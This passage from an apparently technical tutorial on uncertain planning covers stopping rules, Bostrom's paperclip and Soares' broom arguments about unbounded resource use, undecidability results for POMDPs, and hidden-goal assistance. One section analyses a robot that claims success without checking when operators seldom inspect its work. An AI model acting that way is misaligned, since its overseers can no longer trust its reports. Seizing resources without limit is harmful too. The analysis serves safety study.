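Penalizing each check does not help an agent that may stop only when it is certain. If the robot starts at 50% confidence, seven more positive results than negative ones still leave a chance of about one in 4.8 million that it has not reached the goal, and no number of noisy results can reduce that chance to zero. If stopping requires belief-reachability and all the evidence is noisy, the robot will keep checking forever, even after it has succeeded.

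A threshold below 1 solves this problem only if the robot has succeeded. Suppose it may stop once it is 95% sure of success, which takes two more positive results than negative ones. If the kit is out of reach, the robot has a 1 in 81 chance of ever reaching that threshold. Otherwise it keeps checking forever, growing surer that it has failed. The robot therefore also needs a second, lower threshold at which it redoes the job or gives up.

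Both calculations assume that the errors of different checks are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that the sensor is stuck and always gives a positive result. After one, two and three positive results in a row, the robot's belief in success is 89.2%, 97.6% and 98.5%. Further positive results lower it, because a working sensor would probably have given a negative result by then, so a long run suggests that the sensor is stuck. A robot that had to be 99% sure would never stop during such a run. A negative result after four positive ones would raise the belief to 99.86%, because it would prove that the sensor isn't stuck.

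An agent that maximises only its probability of success has no reason to stop either. Suppose the robot cannot use the slow method of delivery but can keep dropping kits, each of which has a 90% chance of landing within reach if all the earlier ones missed. Its probability of success is 95% after one more kit, 99.5% after two and 99.95% after three. Each extra kit raises the probability, so the robot stops only when it runs out.

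### Paperclips and a cauldron

The best-known example of such an agent comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). John Danaher recounts it in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Bostrom argued that a very capable AI system with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible might turn all the resources it could reach into paperclips and machinery for making them. He argues that the problem would remain even if the goal were limited to, say, at least a million paperclips. A sensible Bayesian agent would never assign exactly zero probability to having fallen short, so it would keep making paperclips to reduce that probability further. It might even build a huge computer to look for obscure ways it could have failed.

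If the goal is exactly a million paperclips, making more would overshoot it, so the agent recounts them instead. Its perception or memory might be wrong, and another count might reveal the error.

*Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) makes the same argument with a scene from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. Soares imagines the broom as a program that looks for the actions with the highest expected score, where the score depends only on whether the cauldron is full and extra buckets earn no extra points. If the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full and has resources to spare, it keeps fetching water. The cauldron may have a leak, or "full" may mean slightly above the brim, so fetching more water still raises the expected score.

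Bostrom and Soares are right that an agent with noisy evidence should never be certain. But their conclusion that it would work endlessly also requires that some available action can still improve the outcome and that the agent's objective does not penalize that action. A recount, for example, helps only if the agent would correct any shortage or surplus it found. The robot in the worked example also remained uncertain, but it stopped after a few checks because its objective penalized each one.

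Soares identifies two faults in the broom's program. The score leaves out almost everything else Mickey cares about, such as a dry floor, and the program pushes the expected score as high as it can. Either fault might be tolerable without the other. The broom would have a reason to stop if the score included flood damage, and it might never flood the room if it didn't look so hard for improvements.

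### Would limits on the agent help?

**A penalty for effort.** Suppose a full cauldron is worth 1 and each additional bucket subtracts 0.0001. A broom that is 99.9% sure of success can gain at most 0.001 more, so under its best policy it will fetch at most ten more buckets on average.

This remedy works only if the agent is penalized for using any of the resources available to it. An agent penalized for using buckets but not computation could still think about the cauldron forever. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 12*, a 2014 post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, readers proposed limits on the agent's energy, its computing cycles and the area it may touch. One reader pointed out that Bostrom discusses very similar limits and concludes that constraining the agent would still be extremely difficult.

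A designer needs to penalize the use of every resource, but the penalties don't need to be precise. In the worked example, making the penalty for each check a thousand times smaller lengthened the average search only from one check to fewer than six. This depends on the checks being good and independent. If the agent suspects that all of its ordinary checks share the same flaw, it has a reason to look for new and more elaborate ones, like Bostrom's huge computer.

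Other goals can discourage recounting just as a penalty can, because they compete for the agent's time. This is partly why people rarely recount things endlessly. But a list of finite goals is not enough, because once the agent appears to have met them all, rechecking one no longer delays another. A recurring goal, such as making a million paperclips every year, works better, since recounting this year's paperclips could interfere with making next year's.

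**A deadline** can let the agent stop without being certain. If the task is to deliver milk within the next ten minutes, nothing the agent does after that time can change whether it succeeded, so further checking is worthless to it. "As soon as possible" sounds just as urgent but sets no cutoff, so the agent could deliver the milk and then keep looking for evidence that it had failed, in case it had to deliver it again.

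A deadline does not restrain the agent before it arrives, and a very capable agent could do a lot of damage in ten minutes. But long preparations will not help in so short a time. *Superintelligence 12* suggests that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil should make investing in infrastructure less attractive than working directly on the task. A deadline is therefore most useful when the task is small as well as short.

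The agent could stop once it reaches a confidence threshold, such as being 95% sure of success. According to IEET, Bostrom objects that the agent might reach 95% in a way that people would not find sensible. If the goal is to fill a cauldron, a plan that floods the workshop is also at least 95% likely to succeed, so the threshold does not rule it out.

The wording also matters. "Stop when you are 95% sure" is a stopping rule, whereas "Maximise the chance of becoming 95% sure" is another goal without an end, because the agent can always try to raise that chance slightly. A designer could avoid both problems by asking for the plan that reaches 95% with the lowest total penalty. But then the agent's restraint comes mainly from the penalties, and the remedy again depends on whether they cover everything that matters. The threshold still limits the effort the agent puts into small remaining doubts.

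Danaher is undecided about Bostrom's reply. It relies on possibilities that seem far-fetched, but Danaher accepts that they may be less far-fetched for a very advanced system.

A designer could penalise side effects, meaning changes to the world that the task does not require. One reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence 12* proposed telling the agent to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or otherwise disturbing the world. The reader argued that a designer who can specify "make ten paperclips" should be able to specify the rest.

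This underestimates the difference between the two tasks. A paperclip has a recognisable shape, while "disturbing the world" covers a vast range of events, most of which the designer won't have considered. Any agent that makes paperclips also uses wire and electricity, so someone has to decide which disturbances are acceptable. The agent can also be as unsure about its side effects as it was about the number of paperclips. If checking for damage carries no penalty, the agent will keep checking endlessly, as it did when counting paperclips.

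A partial answer is to apply the penalty to checking and repairing as well as to the original task. The agent would then look for damage only when the expected benefit exceeded the disturbance from looking. The penalty can discourage the agent from turning a workshop into a computer without measuring every disturbance accurately, but it must be large for any plan on that scale, including plans the designer did not foresee.

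### Stopping too early

An agent can also stop too early and report a success it has not achieved. Some false declarations are unavoidable. When the penalty for each check is 1, the best policy in the worked example declares success in half of all cases, and one in ten of those declarations is false. When the penalty is 0.5, one in 82 is false. So the number of false declarations an agent makes is weak evidence of its judgement unless we also know the penalties for its checks and mistakes.

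If an agent declares success only when it is more than 89.1% confident that it has reached the goal, and its beliefs are accurate, at most 10.9% of its declarations should be wrong. If more are wrong, its beliefs are too optimistic.

Suppose the robot's model assumes that its check is right 90% of the time, when the true figure is 70%. After one positive result, the robot calculates a 90% chance of success and declares success, but it is wrong in 30% of these cases. Its expected cost is 1 + ½ × 20 × 0.3 + ½ × 6 = 7. Redoing the job without checking would cost only 6, and this is also the best policy when the model uses the correct figure of 70%.

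An agent with accurate beliefs may still declare success too readily if it does not bear the full consequences of being wrong. Suppose the robot receives a penalty of 20 for a false declaration only when the operator notices it, which happens a fraction d of the time. The expected penalty for a false declaration is then 20d. Starting from 50%, declaring at once has an expected loss of 10d, while checking once and obeying the result has an expected loss of 1 + d + 3. Declaring at once has the lower expected loss whenever d is below 4/9, or about 44%, so the robot reports success without checking and is wrong half the time. A more accurate sensor would not necessarily help, because the robot has so little reason to use it. The operator could inspect more of the robot's work or raise the penalty for the mistakes that inspections reveal.

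Training can also teach an agent to stop too soon. *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (Cheng and Huan, 2025) studies programs that choose a series of experiments and decide when to end it. The reward is the information gained minus the cost of the experiments. Cheng and Huan prove that, for any given way of choosing experiments, stopping is optimal exactly when the reward for stopping now is at least the expected value of continuing.

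The program has to learn both how to choose experiments and how much future experiments are worth, and each depends on the other. Early in training, its experiments are poor, so continuing appears to have little value and the program stops. It therefore runs few long series of experiments and has little chance to learn that better experiments would have made continuing worthwhile. Cheng and Huan address this by forcing the program to continue at first, then gradually letting it decide when to stop. They tested the method on two mathematical benchmarks and on a simulated search for the source of a contaminant. It helped most when the value of later experiments depended strongly on earlier ones.

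They also show how a fixed threshold can go wrong. In one example, the program may run up to six experiments and stops when its accumulated reward reaches 1.8. In one run, it stops after the first experiment and misses higher rewards at the second and third. In another, it never reaches 1.8 and continues past its best point. In a third, it stops close to the best point, but only by chance.

This is consistent with the robot's two-threshold rule. Those thresholds apply to the robot's belief, follow from its penalties, and stay constant because the same check is always available at the same penalty. Cheng and Huan's program has a limited number of experiments, and a threshold on its reward so far does not account for how much reward the remaining experiments could add.

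## What can be computed, and for which problems

The corridor is small enough to solve by hand, but a designer would want a program for larger problems. For some objectives, no program can return a good policy, or even report how well the best one would do, for every POMDP.

### What undecidability rules out

A question about a class of problems is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly for every member of the class in finite time. NP-hardness is a weaker obstacle because it concerns only how long an algorithm takes. Undecidability applies to the class as a whole, so a particular POMDP may still be easy to solve.

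Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, studied agents that have only probabilistic information about their state and no fixed limit on the number of steps. They proved that no algorithm can approximate the highest probability of reaching a target in every such problem. A program that always answers 1/2 is never off by more than 1/2, but Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, note that no algorithm can guarantee an error of at most 1/3. Citing 1989 work by Condon and Lipton, they add that no algorithm can always tell a probability above 2/3 from one below 1/3.

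According to Boutilier and colleagues, planning is undecidable even for an agent that receives no observations. Such an agent has nothing to react to, so its plan is just a list of actions.

This is because a POMDP can check a computer's work. No algorithm can decide, for every program that stores its numbers in counters, whether it eventually halts. Given such a program, we can build a POMDP in which each action writes one symbol. To succeed, the agent must repeatedly write out a full record of the program's run, ending with the halt, with each counter shown as a row of marks.

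The hidden state of the POMDP acts as the checker. It can easily verify which instruction should come next. It must also confirm that a row of n marks has the correct length m at the next step, after allowing for any change the instruction makes. This is harder, because n can be larger than the number of hidden states. Coin tosses solve the problem. Let x = 2^(−10n) and y = 2^(−10m). For each copy of the record, the checker picks one of two games at random:

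- In the "same" game, it tosses ten coins for every mark in both rows. All of them land heads with probability xy.
- In the "different" game, it picks one of the rows at random and tosses twenty coins for each of its marks. All of them land heads with probability (x² + y²)/2.

These probabilities are equal if the rows match. If the rows differ by even one mark, the second is at least 512 times the first. The checker plays the chosen game on every pair of rows in the record and counts a hit only if every coin lands heads, so a single mistake makes a "different" hit at least 512 times as likely.

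Hits are extremely rare, but the agent has unlimited time. The checker waits for up to ten hits and moves to the target if any of them is a "same" hit. If the program halts, the agent can keep writing the true record and reach the target with probability 1 − 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.999. If the program never halts, every finished record contains a mistake, and the agent reaches the target with probability at most 10/513, or about 0.02. An algorithm that could always tell these values apart would also decide which programs halt.

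A planner can still find good policies. For any number of steps k, an algorithm can compute the highest probability of reaching the target within k steps. As k grows, this probability approaches the optimal value without a step limit, so the planner will eventually find a nearly optimal policy. But it may be unable to confirm that the policy is nearly optimal, because it lacks an upper bound that converges to the same value. The verification programs PRISM and Storm compute both lower and upper bounds, but Fijalkow and colleagues point out that these bounds are not guaranteed to converge.

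### Certainty is easier to check than near-certainty

Almost-sure reachability, the problem of deciding whether some policy reaches the target with probability 1, is decidable. Asadi and colleagues list it as EXPTIME-complete, which means an algorithm can solve it in exponential time, but no algorithm can always solve it in polynomial time.

The question is decidable because its answer depends only on which states the agent considers possible (the support of its belief), not on the exact probabilities. A problem with n states has at most 2ⁿ − 1 supports, or 255 for the eight states of the corridor, so an algorithm can search a finite MDP whose states are the supports.

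Limit-sure reachability is a weaker requirement, which holds when the agent can bring its probability of success as close to 1 as it likes. Whether it holds is undecidable. Suppose the robot has one medical kit and must eventually leave it in one of the rooms. With a sensor that is right 80% of the time, it can take more and more readings before choosing, so its probability of success can approach 1 but never equal it. If the sensor is right only 50% of the time, the readings are worthless, and the robot can do no better than 1/2 when the rooms are equally likely. Either reading is always possible with both sensors, so the supports are the same, and an algorithm that uses only the supports cannot distinguish the two cases.

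The value 1 problem is to decide whether an agent without observations can reach its goal with probability arbitrarily close to 1. *What is known about the Value 1 Problem for Probabilistic Automata?* (2014) credits Gimbert and Oualhadj with the proof that this is undecidable. *Two Recursively Inseparable Problems for Probabilistic Automata* (2017) notes that the problem remains undecidable even when every probability is 0, 1/2 or 1. Fijalkow, Gimbert and Oualhadj proved in *Deciding the Value 1 Problem of Probabilistic Leaktight Automata* (2011) that a single random transition is enough to make it undecidable.

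Limiting the agent's memory helps only if the limit is tight. Asadi and colleagues note that the limit-sure question stays undecidable when policies can use any finite amount of memory. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) shows that the question is NP-complete for policies with a small memory. But the best of these policies may be much worse than the best policy overall.

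### When the state is sometimes announced

Another approach is to restrict the problem. In a revealing POMDP, each time the agent enters a state, it has some chance of learning exactly which state it is. The slippery floor would be revealing if the smoke had a 10% chance of clearing briefly after every step. The robot could then keep rolling forward until it saw that it was in room B. The value of belief-reachability, which was 0 in permanent smoke, would be 1.

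Asadi and colleagues prove that an exponential-time algorithm can approximate the highest probability of reaching a target in any revealing POMDP. Limit-sure and almost-sure reachability also coincide in this class, so an agent that can reach the target with probability arbitrarily close to 1 can also reach it with probability 1.

Their proof limits how far ahead the planner must look. They call an action reliable if taking it does not lower the best probability of success the agent can still achieve. Every belief has at least one reliable action. If the agent picks among its reliable actions at random, it has at least some fixed chance q, within some fixed number of steps n, of learning that it is in a terminal state, which is either a target or a state from which no target is reachable. The chance that it still has not learned this after k rounds of n steps is at most (1 − q)^k. If q is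 0.1, this chance falls below 1% after 44 rounds. The planner can ignore later steps with little loss, whereas there is no limit on how long the checker in the undecidability proof may need to finish.

This class is limited because the announcement must cover the whole state. For the robot searching the corridor, the announcement would have to include the victim's room and be possible after every step, wherever the robot was. This is a reasonable model of a vehicle that sometimes gets an exact position fix, but a poor model of an operator who says "make the victim safe" and never explains what "safe" means.

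### When the hidden part never changes

Fijalkow and colleagues study a class that does not require the truth ever to come out. A POMDP is posterior-deterministic if, for every state q, action a and observation o, there is at most one state q′ such that

$$T(o, q' \mid q, a) > 0$$

where T(o, q′ | q, a) is the probability of observing o and moving to q′. In other words, an agent that knew its present state would also know its next state after seeing the observation. The agent's actions can still have random outcomes, provided the observation shows which outcome occurred.

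Each state the agent considers possible has at most one successor, so the number of possible states never increases, and once the agent learns its state, it will also know every later state.

The slippery floor in permanent smoke is not posterior-deterministic, because the robot cannot tell whether an attempt to roll forward has moved it. But the search for a victim who cannot move is posterior-deterministic, even if the robot's wheels slip and its sensor is noisy. After each action the robot sees its new position and gets a sensor reading. The victim stays in the same room, so the old state and the observed position determine the new state.

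The same reasoning applies whenever the hidden goal stays fixed and the agent can see the rest of the state, no matter how many candidate goals there are or how poor the clues are. It fails if the victim can crawl to another room unseen, or if an operator's wishes can change at random without notice.

Such problems are closely related to multiple-environment MDPs, which Raskin and Sankur introduced in 2014 and in which the agent sees its state but does not know which of several MDPs it is acting in. In the corridor, "victim in A" and "victim in B" would be two environments with different clues. Most research on these models is about finding a policy that works well in every environment. If the agent instead has a probability for each environment, the model becomes a POMDP whose hidden part never changes, and is then posterior-deterministic.

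Fijalkow and colleagues prove that an algorithm can approximate the highest probability of reaching a target in any posterior-deterministic POMDP to within any ε > 0. The algorithm builds a tree of possible futures from the initial belief and computes lower and upper bounds on that probability. Expanding the tree alone may never close the gap between the bounds, because a robot with a noisy sensor can take readings forever without ruling out either of two rooms. The algorithm uses three extra operations to close the gap.

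**Split.** Suppose the robot can stay where it is and use its sensor as often as it likes. It can then become as confident as it wants about the victim's room, so its best probability of success is the same as if somebody told it the room now. The algorithm replaces the belief with one branch for each possibility that the readings can distinguish. In the corridor this gives

$$\text{Val}(b) = p\,\text{Val}(A) + (1-p)\,\text{Val}(B)$$

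where Val(A) and Val(B) are the values when the robot knows that the victim is in that room.

A robot without a sensor learns nothing by pacing between the start and the middle cell. It can reach only finitely many beliefs this way, so the algorithm lists every action that leaves the loop and keeps the best one.

Suppose that if the victim is in room B, a look through its window shows them half the time. Each look that shows nothing halves the odds of B but never brings them to zero. The algorithm drops any possibility whose probability falls below ε divided by twice the number of states. With eight states and ε = 0.01, the threshold is 0.000625. If the two rooms start out equally likely, the algorithm drops B after 11 looks that show nothing.

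Each split or cut reduces the number of possible states, and that number never rises again, so no branch can contain more splits and cuts than there are states. In a general POMDP, an unseen random move could bring the dropped possibilities back. Exits can recur, but Fijalkow and colleagues prove that the unresolved part of the tree still shrinks towards zero.

The algorithm is far too slow to use as a planner. Its running time is triply exponential: it can grow like 2^(2^(2^n)), which is already about 10⁷⁷ for n = 3. Nobody has shown that this much time is necessary. The theorem matters because it establishes what is possible in principle.

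### Does this answer the worry about noisy clues?

Saisubramanian and colleagues warned in 2018 that goal-uncertain problems with noisy clues may be undecidable, because they can have infinitely many reachable beliefs. With exact clues there are only finitely many, and the problem reduces to an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem (SSP). The theorem of Fijalkow and colleagues shows that the best probability of success can be approximated even with infinitely many beliefs, as long as the goal stays fixed and the agent sees the rest of the state.

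For a GUSSP as Saisubramanian and colleagues define it, however, this probability is always 1, because the model assumes that a proper policy exists. The theorem is more useful when the agent can fail permanently. Suppose the robot has one kit, the rooms are equally likely, and each reading from its 80% sensor carries a 10% risk of draining the battery. If the robot chooses a room immediately, it succeeds half the time. If it takes one reading first, it succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. After that reading, it succeeds 80% of the time if it goes to the favoured room, but only about 78% of the time if it takes another reading first. The best probability is therefore 0.72.

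The theorem does not address how to minimize expected cost, which was the concern raised in 2018. The split operation assigns no cost to learning, because a delay does not reduce the probability that the robot *eventually* succeeds. But if every reading uses battery power, a policy of becoming almost certain before acting may have a very high expected cost. The two objectives therefore need different methods.

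The two objectives can also rank policies differently. Suppose one route always reaches the goal after 100 steps, while a shortcut reaches it after three steps 99% of the time and otherwise traps the robot forever. If every step in the trap has a cost, the shortcut's expected cost is infinite. If the robot instead always escapes the trap after 1,000 steps, the shortcut has the lower expected cost, about 13 steps, but both routes are equally likely to succeed. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) uses the name MAXPROB for problems in which only the probability of reaching the goal counts.

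### Planning for the lowest expected cost

Expected cost is in one respect the easier objective, because a planner can ignore very long futures and still bound its error. If each step costs at least c_min and a policy's expected total cost is at most C, the probability that the policy is still running after T steps is at most C/(c_min T). Otherwise, the long runs alone would contribute more than C to the expected cost. This argument requires positive costs. If negative costs are allowed, approximating the optimal cost becomes undecidable, a result that Horák and colleagues credit to Chatterjee and colleagues.

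The first planners for Goal-POMDPs, where every action has a positive cost, had no guarantees. *Solving POMDPs* (Bonet and Geffner, 2009) describes RTDP-Bel, which learns from simulated trials. In each trial, it starts from the initial belief, picks the action with the lowest estimated total cost, updates its estimate for the current belief, and simulates an observation. It then continues from the resulting belief until it reaches the goal.

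RTDP-Bel stores its estimates in a table. To keep the table small, it multiplies each probability in the belief by a whole number D and rounds up. With D = 10, the belief (0.22, 0.44, 0.34) becomes (3, 5, 4). Because it rounds up, only impossible states become 0. But different beliefs can share an entry. In the corridor, p = 0.31 and p = 0.39 both become (4, 7), although the optimal costs are 2.93 and 2.83 and the robot should start with B in one case and A in the other. If a problem contains both beliefs, each can overwrite the other's estimate, so the entry may keep changing forever. Bonet and Geffner acknowledge that the method need not converge.

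They also show how to use it on POMDPs with discounted rewards. They subtract every reward from a constant C that is larger than all of them, which gives positive costs. Then they remove the discount factor γ in the same way as for an SSP, by letting the task end with probability 1 − γ after each action. It ends in a new target state that the agent can recognise. If V_R(b) is a policy's expected discounted reward and V_M(b) its expected cost in the new problem, then

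$$V_R(b) = \frac{C}{1-\gamma} - V_M(b)$$

so the policy with the lowest cost is also the one with the highest reward. In the standard tiger problem, the safe door gives a reward of 10, listening −1 and the tiger −100. With C = 11, these become costs of 1, 12 and 111. If γ is 0.95, the task ends after 20 actions on average. The "goal" in the new problem is merely the end of the task, which the agent reaches whether it has found the safe door or met the tiger.

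This conversion let Bonet and Geffner compare RTDP-Bel with point-based planners, which improve their value estimates at selected beliefs and use them to bound the value at all other beliefs. On the six largest test problems, RTDP-Bel found the best policy in four and came within the margin of error of the best in the other two. It did worse on the smaller problems, particularly two mazes called Hallway.

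### Three repairs to a search algorithm

Horák and colleagues' Goal-HSVI was the first practical method for Goal-POMDPs with a guarantee of convergence. It adapts heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), a point-based planner for discounted problems. HSVI keeps a lower and an upper bound on the optimal cost at every belief. At each step of a simulation, it chooses the action that is best under the lower bound, then the observation that contributes most to the gap between the bounds. It then tightens both bounds at the visited beliefs in reverse order, and it stops when the bounds are within ε of each other at the initial belief.

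Without discounting, this can fail in three ways.

HSVI's initial upper bound can be infinite because it comes from policies that repeat a single action forever. In the corridor, "always left" never reaches a victim in B, and "always right" never reaches one in A. Goal-HSVI instead starts from a policy that chooses actions at random. If bumping into an end wall uses a step, this policy takes an average of six steps to find a victim in A and ten in B. With the rooms equally likely, the initial upper bound is 8. This is above the optimal cost of 2.5, but it is finite, so the search can improve it.

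A simulated trial may also never end. With discounting, HSVI tolerates larger gaps further into the future, so it eventually stops looking ahead. Horák and colleagues construct an undiscounted problem in which finishing costs 50 and another action costs 1. The search always prefers the cheaper action and never tries to finish. Goal-HSVI therefore ends each trial after

$$T = \frac{C}{c_{\min}} \cdot \frac{C - \eta\varepsilon}{(1-\eta)\,\varepsilon}$$

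steps. Here C is the highest expected cost of the random policy from any state, and η is the share of the permitted error ε that the planner reserves for gaps in the trials it completes. In the corridor, C is 12 and c_min is 1. With ε = 0.5 and η = 0.8, the limit is 1,392 steps. Under the policy that the search is considering, less than 1% of runs can last that long, so cutting them off adds at most 0.1 to the error.

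Finally, the search may keep returning to the same sequence of actions and observations without making progress. Goal-HSVI keeps a list of the sequences it has finished exploring and does not explore them again.

With these repairs, the algorithm always stops and gives the optimal cost to within ε. The proof assumes that every action outside the goal has a positive cost, that the agent recognises the goal on arrival, and that the goal remains reachable from every state. Horák and colleagues explain that a planner can relax the last assumption by first working out which actions are safe for each support.

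A GUSSP with noisy clues meets all three assumptions, provided that the agent still recognises a true goal on reaching it. A program can therefore approximate the problem's lowest expected cost to any desired accuracy. This largely removes the worry raised in 2018, but it leaves open whether a program can always find the exact optimum.

The problem of when to declare success also fits after a small change. A correct declaration has zero cost in that problem, but costs must be positive. Adding one unit to the cost of every action that ends the task makes the declaration's cost positive. Because the robot ends its task only once, this raises the total cost of every policy that stops by the same one unit and leaves their ranking unchanged. The checks must still have a positive cost of their own.

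Horák and colleagues gave Goal-HSVI 15 minutes per problem and compared it with the best of 12 runs of RTDP-Bel. The Hallway problems are mazes with unreliable movement and sensors. In RockSample, a robot that knows its position looks for good rocks. In Sequencing, a robot that is unsure of its position must inspect several targets in the right order. The table gives the average cost over 250,000 simulated attempts and the share that reached the goal within 2,000 steps.

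| Problem | Goal-HSVI | Its bounds on the optimal cost | RTDP-Bel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 14.4; 100% | 12.8 to 15.0 | 64.7; 97.5% |
| Hallway 2 | 29.2; 100% | 13.4 to 66.4 | 356.1; 83.5% |
| RockSample, 7 rocks | 336.5; 100% | 310.8 to 336.5 | 336.3; 100% |
| Sequencing, 2 targets | 15.5; 100% | 14.0 to 16.0 | 138.9; 93.8% |
| Sequencing, 4 targets | 43.4; 100% | 32.5 to 51.0 | 1,426.5; 29.6% |

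Goal-HSVI did much better than RTDP-Bel when the robot was unsure of its position, and about equally well when it wasn't. RTDP-Bel ran mostly with default settings, so better tuning might have narrowed the difference. Goal-HSVI's guarantee was weaker in practice than in theory, since it reached the required precision of 2 units within the time limit on only two of the eight problems tested. On Hallway 2, the bounds do not rule out a policy that costs less than half as much as the one Goal-HSVI found.

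*A Finite-State Controller Based Offline Solver for Deterministic POMDPs* (Schutz, You and colleagues, 2025) applies some of the same repairs to problems in which only the initial state is uncertain. One example is a robot crossing a forest without knowing which paths are blocked. The robot's actions and observations contain no randomness, so with n states it can reach at most (1 + n)ⁿ beliefs. This limit is finite, but it is already 43 million for eight states, and each uncertain path doubles the number of states. The planner therefore samples possible initial states instead of listing them all.

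Planning is still hard when the hidden goal is fixed and the deadline is short. Helping a person with a hidden goal is PSPACE-complete over a limited number of steps, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The table below compares the main cases, where "approximate" means to within any margin above zero.

| Problem class | Objective | Complexity |
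|---|---|---|
| MDP (visible state) | Find the highest probability of reaching the target | Polynomial time |
| POMDP with a limited number of steps | Decide whether a given total reward is achievable | PSPACE-complete |
| POMDP with discounting | Approximate the best expected total | Computable |
| Any POMDP | Decide whether some policy succeeds with probability 1 | EXPTIME-complete |
| Any POMDP | Decide whether policies can come arbitrarily close to probability 1 | Undecidable |
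| Any POMDP, policies with small memory | The same | NP-complete |
| Any POMDP | Approximate the highest probability of reaching the target | Undecidable |
| Revealing POMDP | The same | Exponential time |
| Posterior-deterministic POMDP, including a fixed hidden goal with noisy clues | The same | Triply exponential time; possibly less |
| GUSSP with exact clues | Find the lowest expected cost | Computable; NP-hard |
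| Goal-POMDP with positive costs, including a GUSSP with noisy clues | Approximate the lowest expected cost | Computable |
| The same with negative costs allowed | Approximate the lowest expected cost | Undecidable |

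## Helping someone whose goal is hidden

Suppose a paramedic joins the robot in the corridor. She has heard by radio which room the victim is in, but a loud alarm prevents her from telling the robot. The robot's job is to help her, for example by opening doors ahead of her, and it can learn the goal by watching her. If people in her position turn towards the correct room 90% of the time, and she turns towards room A, on the left, the robot's belief that the victim is there rises from 0.5 to 0.9, as it would after a reading from a sensor that is 90% accurate.

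Unlike a sensor, though, she can react to what the robot does, and she may turn left partly to show it the way. The simplest models of assistance leave this out.

### The person as part of the environment

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) defines a hidden-goal MDP, in which an assistant helps someone whose fixed goal it cannot see. The model is a tuple ⟨S, G, A, A′, T, R, π, I_S, I_G⟩. S contains the states of the world and G the possible goals. A and A′ are the actions of the person and the assistant, who take turns, and the assistant can usually choose to do nothing. T and R are the transition probabilities and rewards, π is the person's policy, and I_S and I_G are the probabilities of the initial states and goals. The assistant sees the state and everything the person does.

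The remaining component, π, is a model of the person. It gives the probability π(a | s, g) that someone with goal g takes action a in state s. The person doesn't have to act well, but the model must be fixed in advance. After each action the person takes, the assistant updates its belief the way the corridor robot does after a sensor reading, with π(a | s, g) as the likelihood.

Each possible goal defines an ordinary MDP in which the person's next move is part of how the world responds. The assistant cannot tell which of these MDPs it is in, so a hidden-goal MDP is another POMDP whose hidden part, the goal, never changes.

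Fern and colleagues prove that deciding whether the assistant can achieve a given expected reward within a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, as it is for POMDPs in general. The problem remains PSPACE-complete even if every action has a deterministic outcome, because the person can still behave randomly. For ordinary POMDPs, deterministic outcomes reduce the problem to NP-complete.

The proof uses a standard PSPACE-complete problem about a logical formula made of several clauses. Two players take turns setting the formula's variables, and the question is whether the second player can always make every clause true. In the matching assistance problem, the person secretly picks one clause as her goal and sets her variables by tossing coins. The assistant sets the others and earns 1 if her clause is true at the end. It can be sure of the reward only if it can make every clause true whatever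 the coins show. It can see when her clause becomes true, but until then any clause that is still false could be hers.

Fern and colleagues call such problems pathological, because a helper can infer almost nothing about the person's goal from her behaviour until it is too late to help. By contrast, someone who wants a cup usually walks towards the cupboard, so a helper can infer her goal while there is still time to help.

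### Help that the person can ignore

Fern and colleagues therefore define an easier case, the helper-action MDP. Before each of the person's actions, the assistant offers help with one particular action, such as opening one of four doors. If that action suits her goal, she takes it and the pair gets a reward of 1. Otherwise she does what she would have done alone, with no penalty for the offer. An assistant that knew her goal would have every offer accepted. Regret is the difference between that assistant's total reward and the actual assistant's, so it equals the number of offers she rejects.

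Finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete when the environment is random, but a simple rule comes close to the best policy. The assistant keeps a list of the goals that fit everything the person has done. It then offers the action that suits the goals on the list with the largest total initial probability.

Each rejection removes at least half of the probability on the list. If the offer suited at least half, the rejection rules out all those goals. If it suited less than half, so did every alternative, including the action she took instead, and only goals that this action suits can remain. The true goal g always stays on the list, so after n rejections

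$$I_G(g) \le 2^{-n}, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad n \le \log_2 \frac{1}{I_G(g)}$$

The average of this bound over the goals is the entropy of the initial belief. With eight equally likely goals, the person rejects at most three offers, however long the task is. Entropy works as a bound here because every rejection carries the same penalty and is informative, whereas it was a poor guide to whether the corridor robot should look at a monitor.

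The rule also needs little prior knowledge. An assistant that wrongly treats all the goals as equally likely is still rejected at most log₂|G| times. No assistant can do much better on every problem. If the person walks through a series of forks, with one of eight equally likely goals at the end of each path, any assistant will guess wrong half the time and average 1.5 rejections.

Fern and colleagues tested related methods on 12 computer science graduate students. In one task, each student crossed a grid of 49 cells to fetch wood, food or gold, opening a door at every step. Without help, the shortest routes would have taken 750 actions in total. With the better of two assistants, the students needed 339, an average saving of 55% per trial. An assistant that opened doors at random would have saved 25%, and one that knew the goal would have saved 78%. In a kitchen with eight recipes, the better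 assistant cut the total from 3,188 actions to 1,175.

Both assistants chose their actions as QMDP does, so they never acted just to learn. Fern and colleagues then simulated people from the recorded behaviour and let the assistant look ahead. In the grid, this raised the average saving from 54% to 62%, but the assistant took 2.6 seconds to choose each action instead of 0.03. In the kitchen, looking ahead made no significant difference. As with Javdani and colleagues' joystick, most of the information about the goal came from the person's own behaviour.

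The third test used 810 real requests to open or save a file among 226 folders. An existing program suggested three folders once per request, and users needed 1.37 clicks on average. The new assistant revised its suggestions after every click and included folders the user had never opened, which reduced the average to 1.23. This result is weaker evidence because the clicks came from a simulated user who always took the shortest route.

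### A person who can teach

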